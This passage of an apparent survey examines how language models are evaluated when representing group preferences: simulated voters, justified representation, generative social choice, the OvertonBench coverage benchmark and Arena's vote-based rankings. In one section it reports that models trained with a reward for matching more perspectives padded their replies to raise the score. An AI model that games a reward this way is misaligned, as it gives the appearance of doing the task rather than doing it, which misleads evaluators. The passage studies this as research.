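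The outcome also depended on how the projects were listed and numbered, which has nothing to do with preferences. Listing the projects in reverse order reshuffled LLaMA-2's ranking (a tau of −0.2). GPT-4's ranking changed less, but reversing the projects' ID numbers moved some of its least popular projects up. Each simulated voter gave a convincing reason for its ballot, so the problem was visible only in the totals.

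Raising GPT-4's temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the average difference between its ballots (1 minus the Jaccard similarity) from 0.44 to 0.67, while tau fell only from 0.39 to 0.37. Greater variety alone doesn't make the ballots more representative, because completely random ballots would differ by about 0.87 without representing anyone.

### When a close match gives the wrong decision

Tau weights every pair of projects equally, although a city funds only the projects near the top. If a model swaps the two least popular projects, nobody is affected, but if it swaps two projects on either side of the budget cutoff, money moves from one to the other. A score for decisions has to be based on what the group would have done.

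*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) shows how much this can matter. In 2017, a panel of South Koreans discussed whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among those who took a side, 57.0 per cent favoured resuming at the start and 59.2 per cent at the end. The researchers built four sets of agents from the records of real survey respondents, chosen to match the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. Even so, the agents' initial support for resuming ranged from 28.7 to 69.5 per cent across the four sets. After three rounds of debate, it ranged from 30.6 to 49.1 per cent, so all four sets would have halted construction.

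The closest of these results was ten percentage points from the panel's, which would be a respectable match on many survey benchmarks. The set that began at 69.5 per cent was further from the panel's opening figure, but at that stage it had the right majority. Distance alone therefore doesn't show whether the decisions match, but scoring only whether they match would treat 49 and 1 per cent as equally wrong, so distance and decision need separate scores.

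### Which voting rules withstand errors?

Simulated ballots contain so many errors that it matters how the voting rule handles them. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024; final version 2026) simulated voters in US national elections and in a 2023 participatory budgeting vote in Aarau, Switzerland. It measured consistency as the share of head-to-head comparisons between options that had the same result for the people and the models.

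In the US elections, with two options, the simulated ballots were 84.5 per cent consistent with the real ones. In the Aarau vote, with many projects, the figure was only 5.7 per cent. The simulated group outcomes matched the real ones far more closely than the individual ballots did, especially under voting rules designed for proportional results.

One such rule, the method of equal shares, divides the budget equally among voters and spends each voter's share only on projects that voter supports. With 60,000 francs and 100 voters, each share is 600 francs. A 10,000-franc project needs at least 17 supporters who still have their full shares, and a 5,000-franc project needs at least nine. The usual rule, which the researchers call utilitarian greedy, funds projects in order of votes, as in Circleville.

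Equal shares and another proportional rule, Phragmén's, gave outcomes that were 69.9 per cent consistent on average, which the researchers report was 31.6 per cent higher than under the usual rule. But equal shares tends to fund many cheap projects, and a longer list of winners is easier to match. When the researchers kept only as many winners as the usual rule had, the advantage fell to 22.8 per cent.

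The results are probably stable because cheap projects need few supporters. In Aarau, 84 per cent of the equal-shares winners stayed the same even when 80 per cent of the voters were absent. This stability is useful if some ballots are missing or wrong, but it does not by itself show good representation, because a rule that ignored the ballots and always funded the same projects would be perfectly stable.

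Majumdar and colleagues also replaced people who were likely to abstain with simulated voters. This restored more of the full-turnout result than replacing randomly chosen people did, up to 50 per cent more under the equal shares rule. They do not recommend replacing people who choose not to vote. The language models did slightly worse than a conventional predictive model trained on the same personal details, so the findings are better evidence about the voting rules than about any special ability of language models.

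A system can predict individual votes well and still distort which proposals have broad support and what particular groups want. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) found this in systems that fill in the votes people never cast in large online consultations. Its data cover four consultations, nearly 90,000 participants and a million votes. None of the existing methods preserved the full picture of the group.

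### Justified representation

All these comparisons use the people's own decision as the standard, but that decision may be unrepresentative. In Circleville, one district received the whole budget, so a model that predicted the result perfectly would also leave three districts with nothing. Another approach is to judge the winners directly against the ballots.

Suppose a city will fund three projects, and nine residents each approve as many as they like. Six residents approve A, B and C, and three approve only D. Funding the three most-approved projects leaves D's supporters with nothing, although they are a third of the voters and there are three projects to fund.

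*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) turned this complaint into a test. With n voters and k winners, any group of at least n/k voters who all approve a common option must include someone who approves a winner. Here n/k is 3, so D's three supporters form a large enough group. None of them approves A, B or C, so funding those three fails the test. Funding D and any two of A, B and C would pass.

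The test needs the ballots but no answer key, because several results can pass. Aziz and colleagues proved that at least one passing result exists for every set of approval ballots, but several well-known voting rules can still choose one that fails. Proportional approval voting always chooses a result that passes. Under this rule, a voter contributes 1 point for the first winner they approve, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third and so on, and the result with the most points wins.

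The table adds a fifth project, E, which D's three supporters also approve.

| Winners | Points under proportional approval voting | Justified representation |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 × (1 + ½ + ⅓) = 11 | Fails |
| A, B, D | 6 × (1 + ½) + 3 × 1 = 12 | Passes |
| A, D, E | 6 × 1 + 3 × (1 + ½) = 10.5 | Passes |

The last row shows a weakness in the test. A third of the voters get two of the three projects, yet the result passes because everyone in the larger group approves A, and the test requires nothing more. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) points out the same weakness in choosing seven opinions to represent a debate. Two very popular opinions may be enough to pass, so the other five could be anything.

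A stronger version, extended justified representation, fixes this by guaranteeing more to larger groups. If a group is large enough for two winners and its members all approve at least two of the same options, then at least one member must approve at least two of the winners. The six voters meet both conditions, so choosing A, D and E fails the test, while choosing A, B and D passes.

Neither version helps much when there is only one winner. With k equal to 1, a group is entitled to representation only if it includes every voter. If the 100 Zurich residents each approve only their favourite project and the city can fund one, even the car-free street, with 10 votes, passes the test. Justified representation is a test for decisions with several parts, such as a budget, a committee or a summary. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) applies it to the comments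 that an online platform shows at the top of a discussion.

### From ballots to written statements

Many group decisions are texts, and nobody can vote on every possible text. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) extends justified representation to this case. Its method takes people's written opinions and produces a slate, a short list of statements that together represent the group.

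A language model predicts how highly a given person would rate a given statement, and it writes new statements that a given set of people should rate highly. To build a slate of k statements for n people, the method looks for a statement that n/k people would rate as highly as possible, adds it to the slate, sets those people aside as represented, and repeats the search with everyone else.

The researchers judge the slate by balanced justified representation. They assign each person to one statement, with equal numbers per statement. The slate fails if every such assignment leaves a group of at least n/k people who all rate their assigned statements below a certain level but would all rate the same other statement at or above it. The equal numbers prevent results like A, D and E, because one statement can no longer represent two thirds of the people.

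The method would be certain to pass if the model performed both jobs perfectly, but the model makes errors. On a scale from 0 to 6, GPT-4o's predictions of people's ratings were off by 0.93 on average. When two ratings differed, it correctly predicted which was higher 86.7 per cent of the time.

In a test of the whole method, 100 US residents wrote down their views on abortion policy, and the method produced five statements: three in favour of abortion rights, one against, and one uneasy about abortion but in favour of allowing it in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people rated these statements and five others that GPT-4o had written in a single step. Eighty-four said that their assigned statement from the method captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", compared with 78 for the single-step statements.

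The figure of 84 is a little too high because the researchers assigned people to statements after seeing the ratings, choosing the assignment that gave the highest average. This also raised the simpler slate's figure, so the six-point gap is more informative than either figure alone. The gap is small for a sample of 100.

Their other measure turns a pass-or-fail test into a score. For each slate, Fish and colleagues looked for the largest group that would have been better served, at some rating level, by a statement from the other slate. The largest group had five people for their own slate and nine for the simpler one, well below the 20 that would have been a violation. However, the search covered only the five statements on the other slate, and a statement that nobody wrote might have united a larger group. A major strength of the experiment is that people, not a model, gave the ratings.

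In a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) limit the total number of words and let statements vary in length. In their example, nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would give everyone a statement they like, but a reader would think the group was evenly split. Under the balanced version of their test, the majority's opinion gets 90 per cent of the words.

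The researchers scored slates by checking 100 other statements and counting how many revealed an ignored group. On three sets of drug reviews and one public consultation, the share was 5 to 19 per cent for their method and 13 to 68 per cent for four alternatives. But the 100 statements came from the method's own earlier drafts, and GPT-4o estimated all the ratings. It estimated them in one way while building the slates and in another while scoring them. The two sets of estimates had a relatively low correlation, so at least one of them must predict poorly what people would have said.

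### Judging a population from a sample

A benchmark can rarely cover every person's preference on every issue. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) studies a decision-maker who sees only a random sample of pairs, each made up of a person and their preference on one issue. The decision-maker must then choose a position on every issue, including those missing from the sample.

For yes-or-no issues, a set of positions can be scored by the share of sampled preferences that agree with it. Choosing the set with the highest score risks overfitting, which means choosing positions that suit the sample better than the population. Suppose there are 1,000 possible policy packages that each match exactly half of the population's preferences. If their scores vary independently, the best of them will probably match about 66 of 100 sampled preferences by chance, and the decision-maker will wrongly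 conclude that it is more popular than the others.

Qiu proves that the sample score of every available package will be within ε of its population score, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of sampled pairs is at least

(c/ε²) · V · (log V + log 1/ε + log 1/δ).

Here c is a constant, and V, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of issues on which the packages include every possible combination of yes and no. Halving the acceptable error takes slightly more than four times as many pairs. A larger V means the choice of packages is more flexible, which also requires more pairs. The proof does not give a value for c, so the formula shows how the sample must grow but cannot be used to calculate how many people to survey.

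This score is the average share of people who agree with the decision on each issue, so siding with the majority every time gives the highest score whenever that combination of decisions is available. A city that did this could overrule the same minority on every issue. The result on sampling is valuable, but a high score does not show that the decisions are proportional.

For issues with three or more options, Qiu proves a counterpart to Arrow's theorem. If every combination of rankings is available, no method based on such samples can satisfy probabilistic versions of all three of these conditions: respecting unanimous preferences, ignoring irrelevant alternatives and converging as the sample grows. A larger survey can reduce sampling error, but the conditions would still conflict.

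### Representative statements and useful ones

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studies group decisions on a public website where AI agents take part in discussions for their users. An agent interviews its user, writes an opinion for them, may propose a group statement, and ranks the statements it and other agents have proposed. The Schulze method, a voting rule that uses head-to-head comparisons, picks the winning statement.

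The researchers compared ten methods of producing a single group statement from the same opinions. To score representativeness, a language model judge read each agent's profile and opinion, then chose between the statement and a baseline that a model had written in one step. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and only consistent choices counted. To score actionability, a judge rated from 1 to 5 how close the statement was to a policy someone could carry out. The table gives results for four of the ten methods, with the GPT judge's figure before the Claude judge's.

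| Method | Preferred to the baseline | Actionability |
|---|---|---|
| Website's method (Schulze) | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Same rankings, different counting method | 57% / 88% | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| Baseline: one model writes the statement | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| One model, told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

The website's method produced the most representative statements, and the "be specific" prompt produced the most actionable ones. Low and colleagues reasonably explain that a statement that suits everyone has to stay close to what they already agree on, which tends to make it vague, while naming a deadline or the body responsible means taking a position that some of them will reject.

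But the size of the trade-off depends heavily on the judge. When the model was told to be specific, the GPT judge rated its statement far less representative than the baseline, while the Claude judge rated it much more representative and only six points behind the website's method. The comparison is good evidence that representativeness and actionability need separate scores, but because the judges disagreed and it used only ten discussions, it is weak evidence about how much of one a group must give up for the other.

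The agents' users did not rate the statements, and the agents may not have represented them well. Opinions that agents wrote without a new interview were more alike than those based on an interview about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Users could correct their agent's opinions, but only eight of 91 users had done so. A statement can therefore score well by reflecting what the agents wrote, even if their users think something else.

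### Where an answer key still helps

A model has to read preferences correctly before it can combine them, and an answer key can test whether it does. If ten residents have ranked the projects, the number who put the trees above the studio is a matter of fact. But if four residents prefer the trees, three prefer the studio and three ranked neither, nobody can tell from the ballots which has more support, and the key should list "cannot be determined" as the correct answer.

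The test by Hosseini and colleagues, in which the correct answer to such questions is "cannot be determined", also shows what models assume when they lack information about preferences. In one task, models must say which of two bundles a person would prefer, given only a ranking of single items. For example, if a resident ranks the buses first, then the trees, the studio and the car-free street, the ranking does not show whether the resident would rather have the buses and the car-free street or the trees and the studio. All four models in the study, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost always chose the bundle with the top-ranked item, even when that bundle had only one item and the other had 20. They rarely mentioned that this was an assumption.

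A model that divides a city's budget this way would favour packages built around one popular project, and its decision would appear to follow from the ballots. Letting the models write and run code removed the errors caused by long lists when the answer was determined, but they got every undetermined comparison wrong because they wrote their assumption into the program.

Models were more likely to recognize missing information when "there is not enough information to decide" was a multiple-choice option. On one task, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to choose that option even when the rankings settled the question. A good test therefore needs similar numbers of questions that the rankings settle and questions that they don't. Otherwise, a model could do well by always giving a definite answer or never giving one.

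An answer key can also test whether a model applies a named voting rule correctly or recognizes winners that satisfy justified representation, but it cannot show which rule the group should use.

### Who chooses the rule?

Every score in this section favours some ways of treating people over others. Average agreement favours majorities, while justified representation protects groups that are large enough and agree on something. Even tests of proportionality can differ in subtle ways. Fish and colleagues describe two people who each have a statement that fits them exactly, worth 3 to them and nothing to the other person, and two vaguer statements worth 2 to both. Extended justified representation adds up what each person gets from the whole slate, so it favours the two vague statements, which give each person 4 points instead of 3. The balanced version counts only the statement assigned to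 each person, so it favours the two exact ones. The ratings cannot show which slate is better, because the two tests define representation differently.

In one case from Du's study of two users who share one choice, the users let the model decide how to combine their ratings. GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus chose the option with the higher total rating, while Claude Sonnet 5 chose the one that was better for the less satisfied user.

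When the ratings were made up and the users gave no instructions about the rule, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the option with the higher total rating in 95.5 per cent of the cases where it made a recommendation, compared with 43.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. A benchmark that scored total satisfaction would rank GPT-5.6 Sol far above Claude, while one that scored the worse-off user's satisfaction would reverse the order. Neither model has a fixed policy. With real film ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol's figure fell to 55.6 per cent, and repeating the same prompt changed Claude's choice in about a fifth of cases.

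When the users said that they wanted to decide how to trade off their preferences, the three models made a recommendation in only one of 3,600 cases where the two rules disagreed. They almost always explained which option each rule would favour and asked the users to choose. General caution alone doesn't explain this, because when both users had the same favourite, the models still recommended it in 82.8 to 100 per cent of cases. Benchmark designers could give credit for leaving the choice to users without deciding which rule is right.

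When a decision cannot wait for such a conversation, the people running the vote can choose the rule beforehand. Aarau promoted equal shares while residents were still proposing projects, so they could know how the city would count their votes. Benchmark designers can also name their rule in advance, and they can report results under other rules to show which conclusions depend on the choice. Asking the reference population to pick the rule would give the rule more authority, but if people disagree about which rule to use, someone has to decide how to count their votes on that question.

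## Can a free-text answer be scored by how many views it represents?

A model that answers a resident's question about city projects can describe several views in one reply, even if the city can fund only one project. A researcher can therefore ask the model an open question with no answer key and count how many of the views people hold are represented in the reply. This measures representativeness in the sense of coverage.

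Poole-Dayan and colleagues scored free-text answers by how many views they represent, using a benchmark called OvertonBench. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, representative of the country by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Of the benchmark's 60 questions, 15 concern political disputes such as gun control, and 45 concern values and everyday life, such as whether piracy is theft. Eight models from 2024 and 2025 wrote one reply to each question.

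Each participant worked through three questions, so each question had about 60 participants. They wrote a short statement of their own view, then rated each of the eight replies from 1 to 5 for how well it represented their perspective. They then voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

The researchers used these votes to sort participants into groups whose members tended to agree with the same statements. Each group counts as one viewpoint. A reply covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4, which stands for "mostly represented". The reply's coverage is

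C = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K) / K,

where K is the number of viewpoints on the question, and each c is 1 if the reply covers that viewpoint and 0 if it doesn't. A weighted version uses p, each viewpoint's share of the participants:

C_w = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + p_Kc_K.

On the gun-control question, a reply that covers two of the six viewpoints has a coverage of 0.33. If those two are support for stricter laws, held by about 61 per cent of participants, and a mixed position, held by about 5 per cent, its weighted coverage is about 0.66. OpenAI's o4-mini got these scores. The other seven models scored 0 on both measures, so no group, including the largest, felt mostly represented by their replies.

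### What the scores showed

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage across all questions. The table gives results for five of the eight models, adjusted for question difficulty.

| Model | All questions | All questions, weighted | Political questions | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
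| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

The typical reply covered about two in five viewpoints. Only Gemma differed reliably from the average model on the unweighted score. DeepSeek V3 came first overall because three quarters of the questions were about everyday life. It came last on the political questions, where o4-mini came first. If the two sets counted equally, o4-mini would lead.

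Poole-Dayan and colleagues also pooled the replies, counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it. The pooled score was 0.687, so nearly a third of the viewpoints were not represented in any reply. For comparison, a model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.169.

The models look worse on the weighted score. A model that covered only the largest group's viewpoint on every question would score 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that. The researchers suggest that people who share a view don't always agree about whether a reply represents it, which makes an average of 4 hard to reach in a large group.

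### How much should a rare view count?

The two versions of the score can disagree completely about the same reply, as some of the results on single questions show.

| Model and topic | Viewpoints covered | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Russia as an ally | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Russia as an ally | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gay conversion therapy | 2 of 13 | 0.15 | 0.82 |

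Claude's reply about Russia covered four viewpoints, half the total, but only 7 per cent of participants held them. About 60 people answered, so that is roughly four people, probably one for each viewpoint. Claude's reply on conversion therapy covered viewpoints held by 82 per cent of participants but scored less than a third as much. The 11 viewpoints it missed were probably also held by one person each.

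Equal weights stop a model from scoring well by repeating the majority's opinion, but they make the score depend heavily on how finely the researchers divide opinion. Suppose a reply about the Zurich projects satisfies the 40 residents who want night buses and the 30 who want trees, but not the supporters of the music studio or the car-free street. Its coverage is 2/4, or 0.50. If the grouping method splits the bus supporters into those who want later buses and those who want more frequent ones, coverage rises to 3/5, or 0.60, although nobody has changed their mind. Weighted coverage stays at 0.70. Wu and Bodhwani warn that splitting one perspective in two can likewise increase its influence in systems that give equal weight to several component models.

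The groups in OvertonBench reflect real differences of opinion. Of the statements they voted on, members approved on average of 85 per cent of those by others in their group and 49 per cent of those by outsiders. The gap is partly due to the method, because the researchers used the same votes to form the groups. The silhouette score, a standard measure of how cleanly groups separate, averaged 0.38 out of a maximum of 1, which the researchers describe as moderate separation with some overlap. The count of six views on gun control is therefore an estimate, and a different method could have found four or nine.

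The rankings also depend on the threshold of 4. When the researchers lowered it to values between 3.6 and 3.9, the new model rankings typically had a Kendall's tau of 0.64 with the original ranking, which means that about five of the 28 pairs of models swapped order. The top three models stayed the same. The rankings are fairly stable across this range, but the range is narrow, and these results don't show what would happen if "partly represented" were enough.

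Any such threshold also treats small groups differently from large ones. Suppose each person is equally likely to rate a reply 5 or 2. A large group will average about 3.5, so the reply won't count as covering its viewpoint, but a group of one has a 50% chance of being covered. This may be another reason why the models so often missed the largest viewpoint.

### Feeling represented and being included

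Sorensen and colleagues defined this kind of pluralism by what a reply contains. OvertonBench measures whether people feel represented, which can give a different result. If a reply gives one fair paragraph to each of the four Zurich projects, a resident who wants the buses might rate it 3 because three quarters of it argues for something else. If everyone rates it 3, the reply counts as covering no viewpoints and scores 0. A reply that argues only for the buses might get a 5 from their supporters and score 0.25.

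Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, ran into this problem when they used a model to simulate the participants' ratings. They report that under the original instructions, the model often favoured replies that took one side over replies that presented several. They therefore told the model to look for at least one clear perspective that matched the participant's view. Under that rule, the four-paragraph reply would probably score 1. They acknowledge that this changes what the benchmark measures, so their scores can't be compared with the original ones.

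A person's own rating can reveal that a reply mentions a view but misstates it or treats it dismissively, which a check for inclusion may miss. But ratings also reflect what people like in a reply. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) collected people's reasons for liking replies to political questions, and some praised a balanced presentation while others preferred a clear, reasoned position. This suggests that two people could rate the same balanced reply differently even if it describes their views equally well.

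An earlier study, Model Slant, asked people to compare pairs of replies and judge which way they leaned politically. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared those judgments with their own coverage scores for the seven models and 15 questions that the two studies shared. Models with higher coverage tended to seem less neutral, with a correlation of −0.41. The researchers suggest that a model can seem neutral by giving a bland, centrist answer that leaves out minority views, while one that includes more views may strike readers as biased.

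Some replies may also have gained coverage by taking a side. On climate policy, o4-mini covered one viewpoint of four, the one that favoured regulation, which about 80 per cent of participants held. Three other models covered none, and the remaining four covered one held by about 5 per cent. A reply that leans towards the majority can seem slanted and still make more people feel represented than a careful one. With only seven models, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the data are compatible with no relationship. Still, neutrality can't be used to measure coverage, since o4-mini had the highest coverage on the political questions and ranked as the second most slanted model in the earlier study.

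### Can a model replace the people who rate the replies?

Collecting 28,992 ratings for every new set of models would be slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested an automated judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro read a participant's written view and their ratings of seven replies, then predicted their rating of the eighth. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. The average of the participant's other seven ratings was off by 0.70, so most of the judge's accuracy could have come from knowing how generously each person rated.

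The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the judge's scores and the human ones, but the rankings behind that figure were still based mostly on human ratings. For each of the eight models in turn, they replaced only that model's human ratings with predictions and kept the human ratings of the other seven. They then compared the resulting ranking with the original and averaged the eight correlations.

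A harder test is to rank all eight models by their predicted scores and compare the result with the human ranking. Using the published scores, the rank correlation is only about 0.26. It is this low mostly because of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people ranked seventh and the judge ranked first. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.68. These figures are imprecise because the models' scores are close together, but they give much less reason to trust the judge's rankings than 0.88 does.

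The researchers recommend using the judge as a cheap first filter. A developer would keep the four to six models with the highest predicted scores and have people rate only those. In their test, the judge's top four models included three of the four that people rated highest, but its top two included only one of people's top two, so a shorter list is riskier.

The judge also needs each participant's statement and some of their ratings, so a researcher who adds a question has to recruit participants again. For a new model on the old questions, the judge predicts how the original participants would have reacted. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used it this way on the political questions, where Grok 4 got 0.348, GPT-5.1 got 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro got 0.188. The gap between Grok 4 and GPT-5.1 is much smaller than the judge's error of 0.10 on Claude, so it is weak evidence that Grok 4 is better.

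A follow-up in Switzerland used simulated raters instead of people. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, built agents from the voting records and speeches of 138 members of parliament and grouped them into factions within their parties. The agents rated their party's press releases and model-written statements meant to bridge the factions, with a coverage threshold of 3.75. The model's statements covered reliably more factions than the press release in 47 of 62 comparisons.

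But the model had revised its statements over five rounds using feedback from the same agents, whereas the press officers had no such feedback and were probably trying to argue for a position. No members of parliament rated the statements or the press releases. As a check, Gudiño-Rosero compared the agents' ratings of press releases with ratings a model produced from the members' later speeches. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats, 0.43 for the Liberals and lower for the Centre party. The evidence is therefore weakest for the Liberals and the Centre, which had the best results, with nine improvements in ten.

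Judges that check which views an answer includes can also make mistakes. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from online debates, found that models overestimate how many viewpoints a text contains and misread concessions. A judge might therefore count "night buses are useful, but trees would help more people" as support for both projects.

### Do long answers win?

If a score counts views, a model can try to raise it by listing as many as possible. When Fu and colleagues trained small models with a reward for matching more perspectives on a reference list, the replies kept getting longer during training. When they added a reward for making the perspectives distinct from one another, the length levelled off and coverage stayed about the same, so the extra text had mostly been padding.

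Longer replies don't always cover more views. After training, a model with 3 billion parameters wrote summaries averaging 327 tokens and matched the reference list better than GPT-OSS-20B, which averaged 897. The length comparison is a little unfair because the 327 tokens exclude a list of perspectives that the trained model writes before its summary.

One remedy is to limit the length of answers, as Gudiño-Rosero did by capping generated statements at 200 tokens. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) instead tests eight models under six length conditions, and scores the priority and elaboration of arguments separately from their coverage. The separate scores matter because a reply could mention all four Zurich projects but spend most of its words on the buses.

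Wu and Bodhwani propose pairing coverage with a second score, validity:

Coverage = matched views / views people hold,

Validity = matched views / views in the reply.

Suppose residents hold four views and a reply lists eight, three of which match. Its coverage is 0.75, but its validity is only 0.375 because no resident holds the other five. A reply that lists only the three matching views has the same coverage and a validity of 1. Someone still has to merge paraphrases before counting, or a reply could raise its score by repeating a popular view in different words.

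### Other ways to divide up opinion

Several studies from 2026 use what people have written instead of asking them to rate replies. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, split natural crowd responses into small, non-overlapping claims and check how many a model's reply covers. They found that coverage fell when the user revealed their own belief. OvertonBench would not detect this drop, because it gives models only the question. A user who says they want more trees may therefore see fewer arguments for the buses than one who only asks about the projects.

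The score also depends on the size of the unit being counted. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared book reviews by people and models. When Gemini 2.5 wrote as a range of personas, its reviews together touched on 98 per cent of the topics that human reviewers raised. Coverage of perspectives, which combine several topics within a review, was considerably lower for every model. Models can thus mention nearly every topic people raise without reproducing the ways people combine them. These scores describe a whole set of reviews, so a single reader might still see only one perspective.

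*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares models' outputs with individual human responses without grouping them into views. It therefore doesn't have to decide whether there are four views or nine, and it can detect differences in events or expression that broad categories hide. *Argument Collapse* (2026) instead measures variety, as the share of essays in a debate whose main argument appears in no other essay. Asking models for diverse essays raised that share. But an argument that no person would make also counts as unique, so variety alone is not evidence of representation.

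### Who decides which views belong?

Sorensen and colleagues wanted a reply to include all reasonable answers, but OvertonBench doesn't separately test whether a view is reasonable. It counts any view that forms a group, even a group of one, and its questions include whether aliens exist and which conspiracy theory is likely to be true. A perfect score could therefore require a model to represent a belief that one participant in 60 holds and that the evidence contradicts.

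A minimum group size would remove most such views, but also those of small minorities with good arguments. Having experts screen the views would protect those minorities but give the experts a lot of power over the result. Either way, a benchmark should publish the list of views it counts, so that readers can see which view an answer left out when it loses a point.

The source of the list of views can change which model scores higher. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on perspectives that a model wrote and people later reviewed. On that kind of list, the trained model scored 47.2 and GPT-5.4 scored 39.2. On the viewpoints of OvertonBench's participants, with simulated ratings and the revised instructions, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher, at 0.441 to the trained model's 0.428.

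Even a list of views that comes entirely from people reflects the population they were drawn from. OvertonBench took its everyday questions from a dataset with contributors around the world, but only English speakers in the United States supplied the views. In a survey of research up to October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani found four studies of coverage that met their criteria. All four measured coverage for a single overall population, not separately by country or by group within a country. A reply about whether children should look after their parents in old age could therefore score well by covering Americans' views while leaving out views that are common elsewhere.

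## Do rankings built on people's votes represent the people?

Arena, the best-known benchmark without an answer key, ranks models by people's votes. It opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena, then Arena. A user types any request, gets replies from two unnamed models, and votes for the better reply or declares a tie. LMArena (2025) reported a total of over 3 million votes in May 2025, and Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported more than 10 million a year later.

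Each vote records a person's own preference, but only for one reply over another, so the ranking may not show how well models represent what people want. A Zurich resident who asks about the four projects might vote for the clearer reply even if it leaves out the trees they want. Even as a measure of which models people like, the ranking depends on how the site combines the votes, who casts them and what they ask about.

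### From votes to scores

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) presented the platform and its ranking method, which uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Each model has a single score R, and the probability that a voter prefers model i to model j is

P(i over j) = 1 / [1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400)].

The number 400 only sets the units, which come from chess ratings. A computer looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

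The formula can rank two models that no voter has compared. Suppose model A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with model B, and B wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with model C. Each result means odds of 1.5 to 1 and a gap of about 70 points. A is therefore about 140 points ahead of C, with odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, so A should beat C 69 per cent of the time.

The gaps at the top are now much smaller than that. The table uses scores for 16–22 November 2026 from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the leaderboard by the Chinese news site IT之家.

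| Comparison | Gap in points | Expected share for the higher-ranked model, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|
| 7th and 10th | 2 | 50.3% |
| 1st and 2nd | 7 | 51.0% |
| 1st and 10th | 26 | 53.7% |
| 1st and 18th | 37 | 55.3% |

If voters compared the first and 18th models directly, the 18th would win nearly 45 per cent of the time.

### A small lead can hide two camps

Suppose 55 per cent of voters always prefer model A and 45 per cent always prefer model B. A then leads by 35 points. It would have the same lead if every voter found the two models almost equally good and picked A 55 per cent of the time. Voters would lose almost nothing in the second case if everyone were given A, but in the first case almost half of them would always get the model they like less.

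Repeated votes by the same person on the same pair of models could distinguish these cases. A voter with a firm preference would choose the same model twice, while a voter who picks A 55 per cent of the time would do so only 50.5 per cent of the time (0.55² + 0.45²). But the Bradley–Terry formula can't use this information because it has no term for the voter.

In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) show that the same problem can affect a longer ranking. They imagine two populations ranking six models, a to f. In the first, 60 per cent of people rank the models from a to f, and the other 40 per cent rank them in reverse. In the second, ten groups of equal size each rank the models differently. Every group's favourite is a, b or c, and every group puts f fourth.

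For every pair of models, 60 per cent of people in each population prefer the one that comes first alphabetically, so the Bradley–Terry ranking is a, b, c, d, e, f in both. Everyone in the second population will find their favourite if they try the top three models, but 40 per cent of people in the first will find only the three they like least, and their favourite is ranked last.

The researchers propose a test called local stability, which is related to justified representation but uses rankings instead of approvals. A ranking passes if, for every k, no more than 1/k of people prefer the same lower-ranked model to all of the top k. In the first population, 40 per cent prefer f to all of the top three, which is more than a third, so the ranking fails. Moving f up to third place would fix this. When k is 1, the limit is 100 per cent, so the test allows either model to come first in the 55/45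 example.

To see whether this could happen with real models, Haghtalab and colleagues simulated voters using a release of about 140,000 Arena votes. They created one group of voters for each of the 20 largest categories of request and had them rank the top 20 models. Each group's typical ranking was the Bradley–Terry ranking for its category, and they varied how closely individual voters followed it. When voters followed it closely, the top four and the top five models in the overall ranking both failed the test. With more variation, only the top five failed, and with a lot of variation none did, because no large group agreed on a neglected model.

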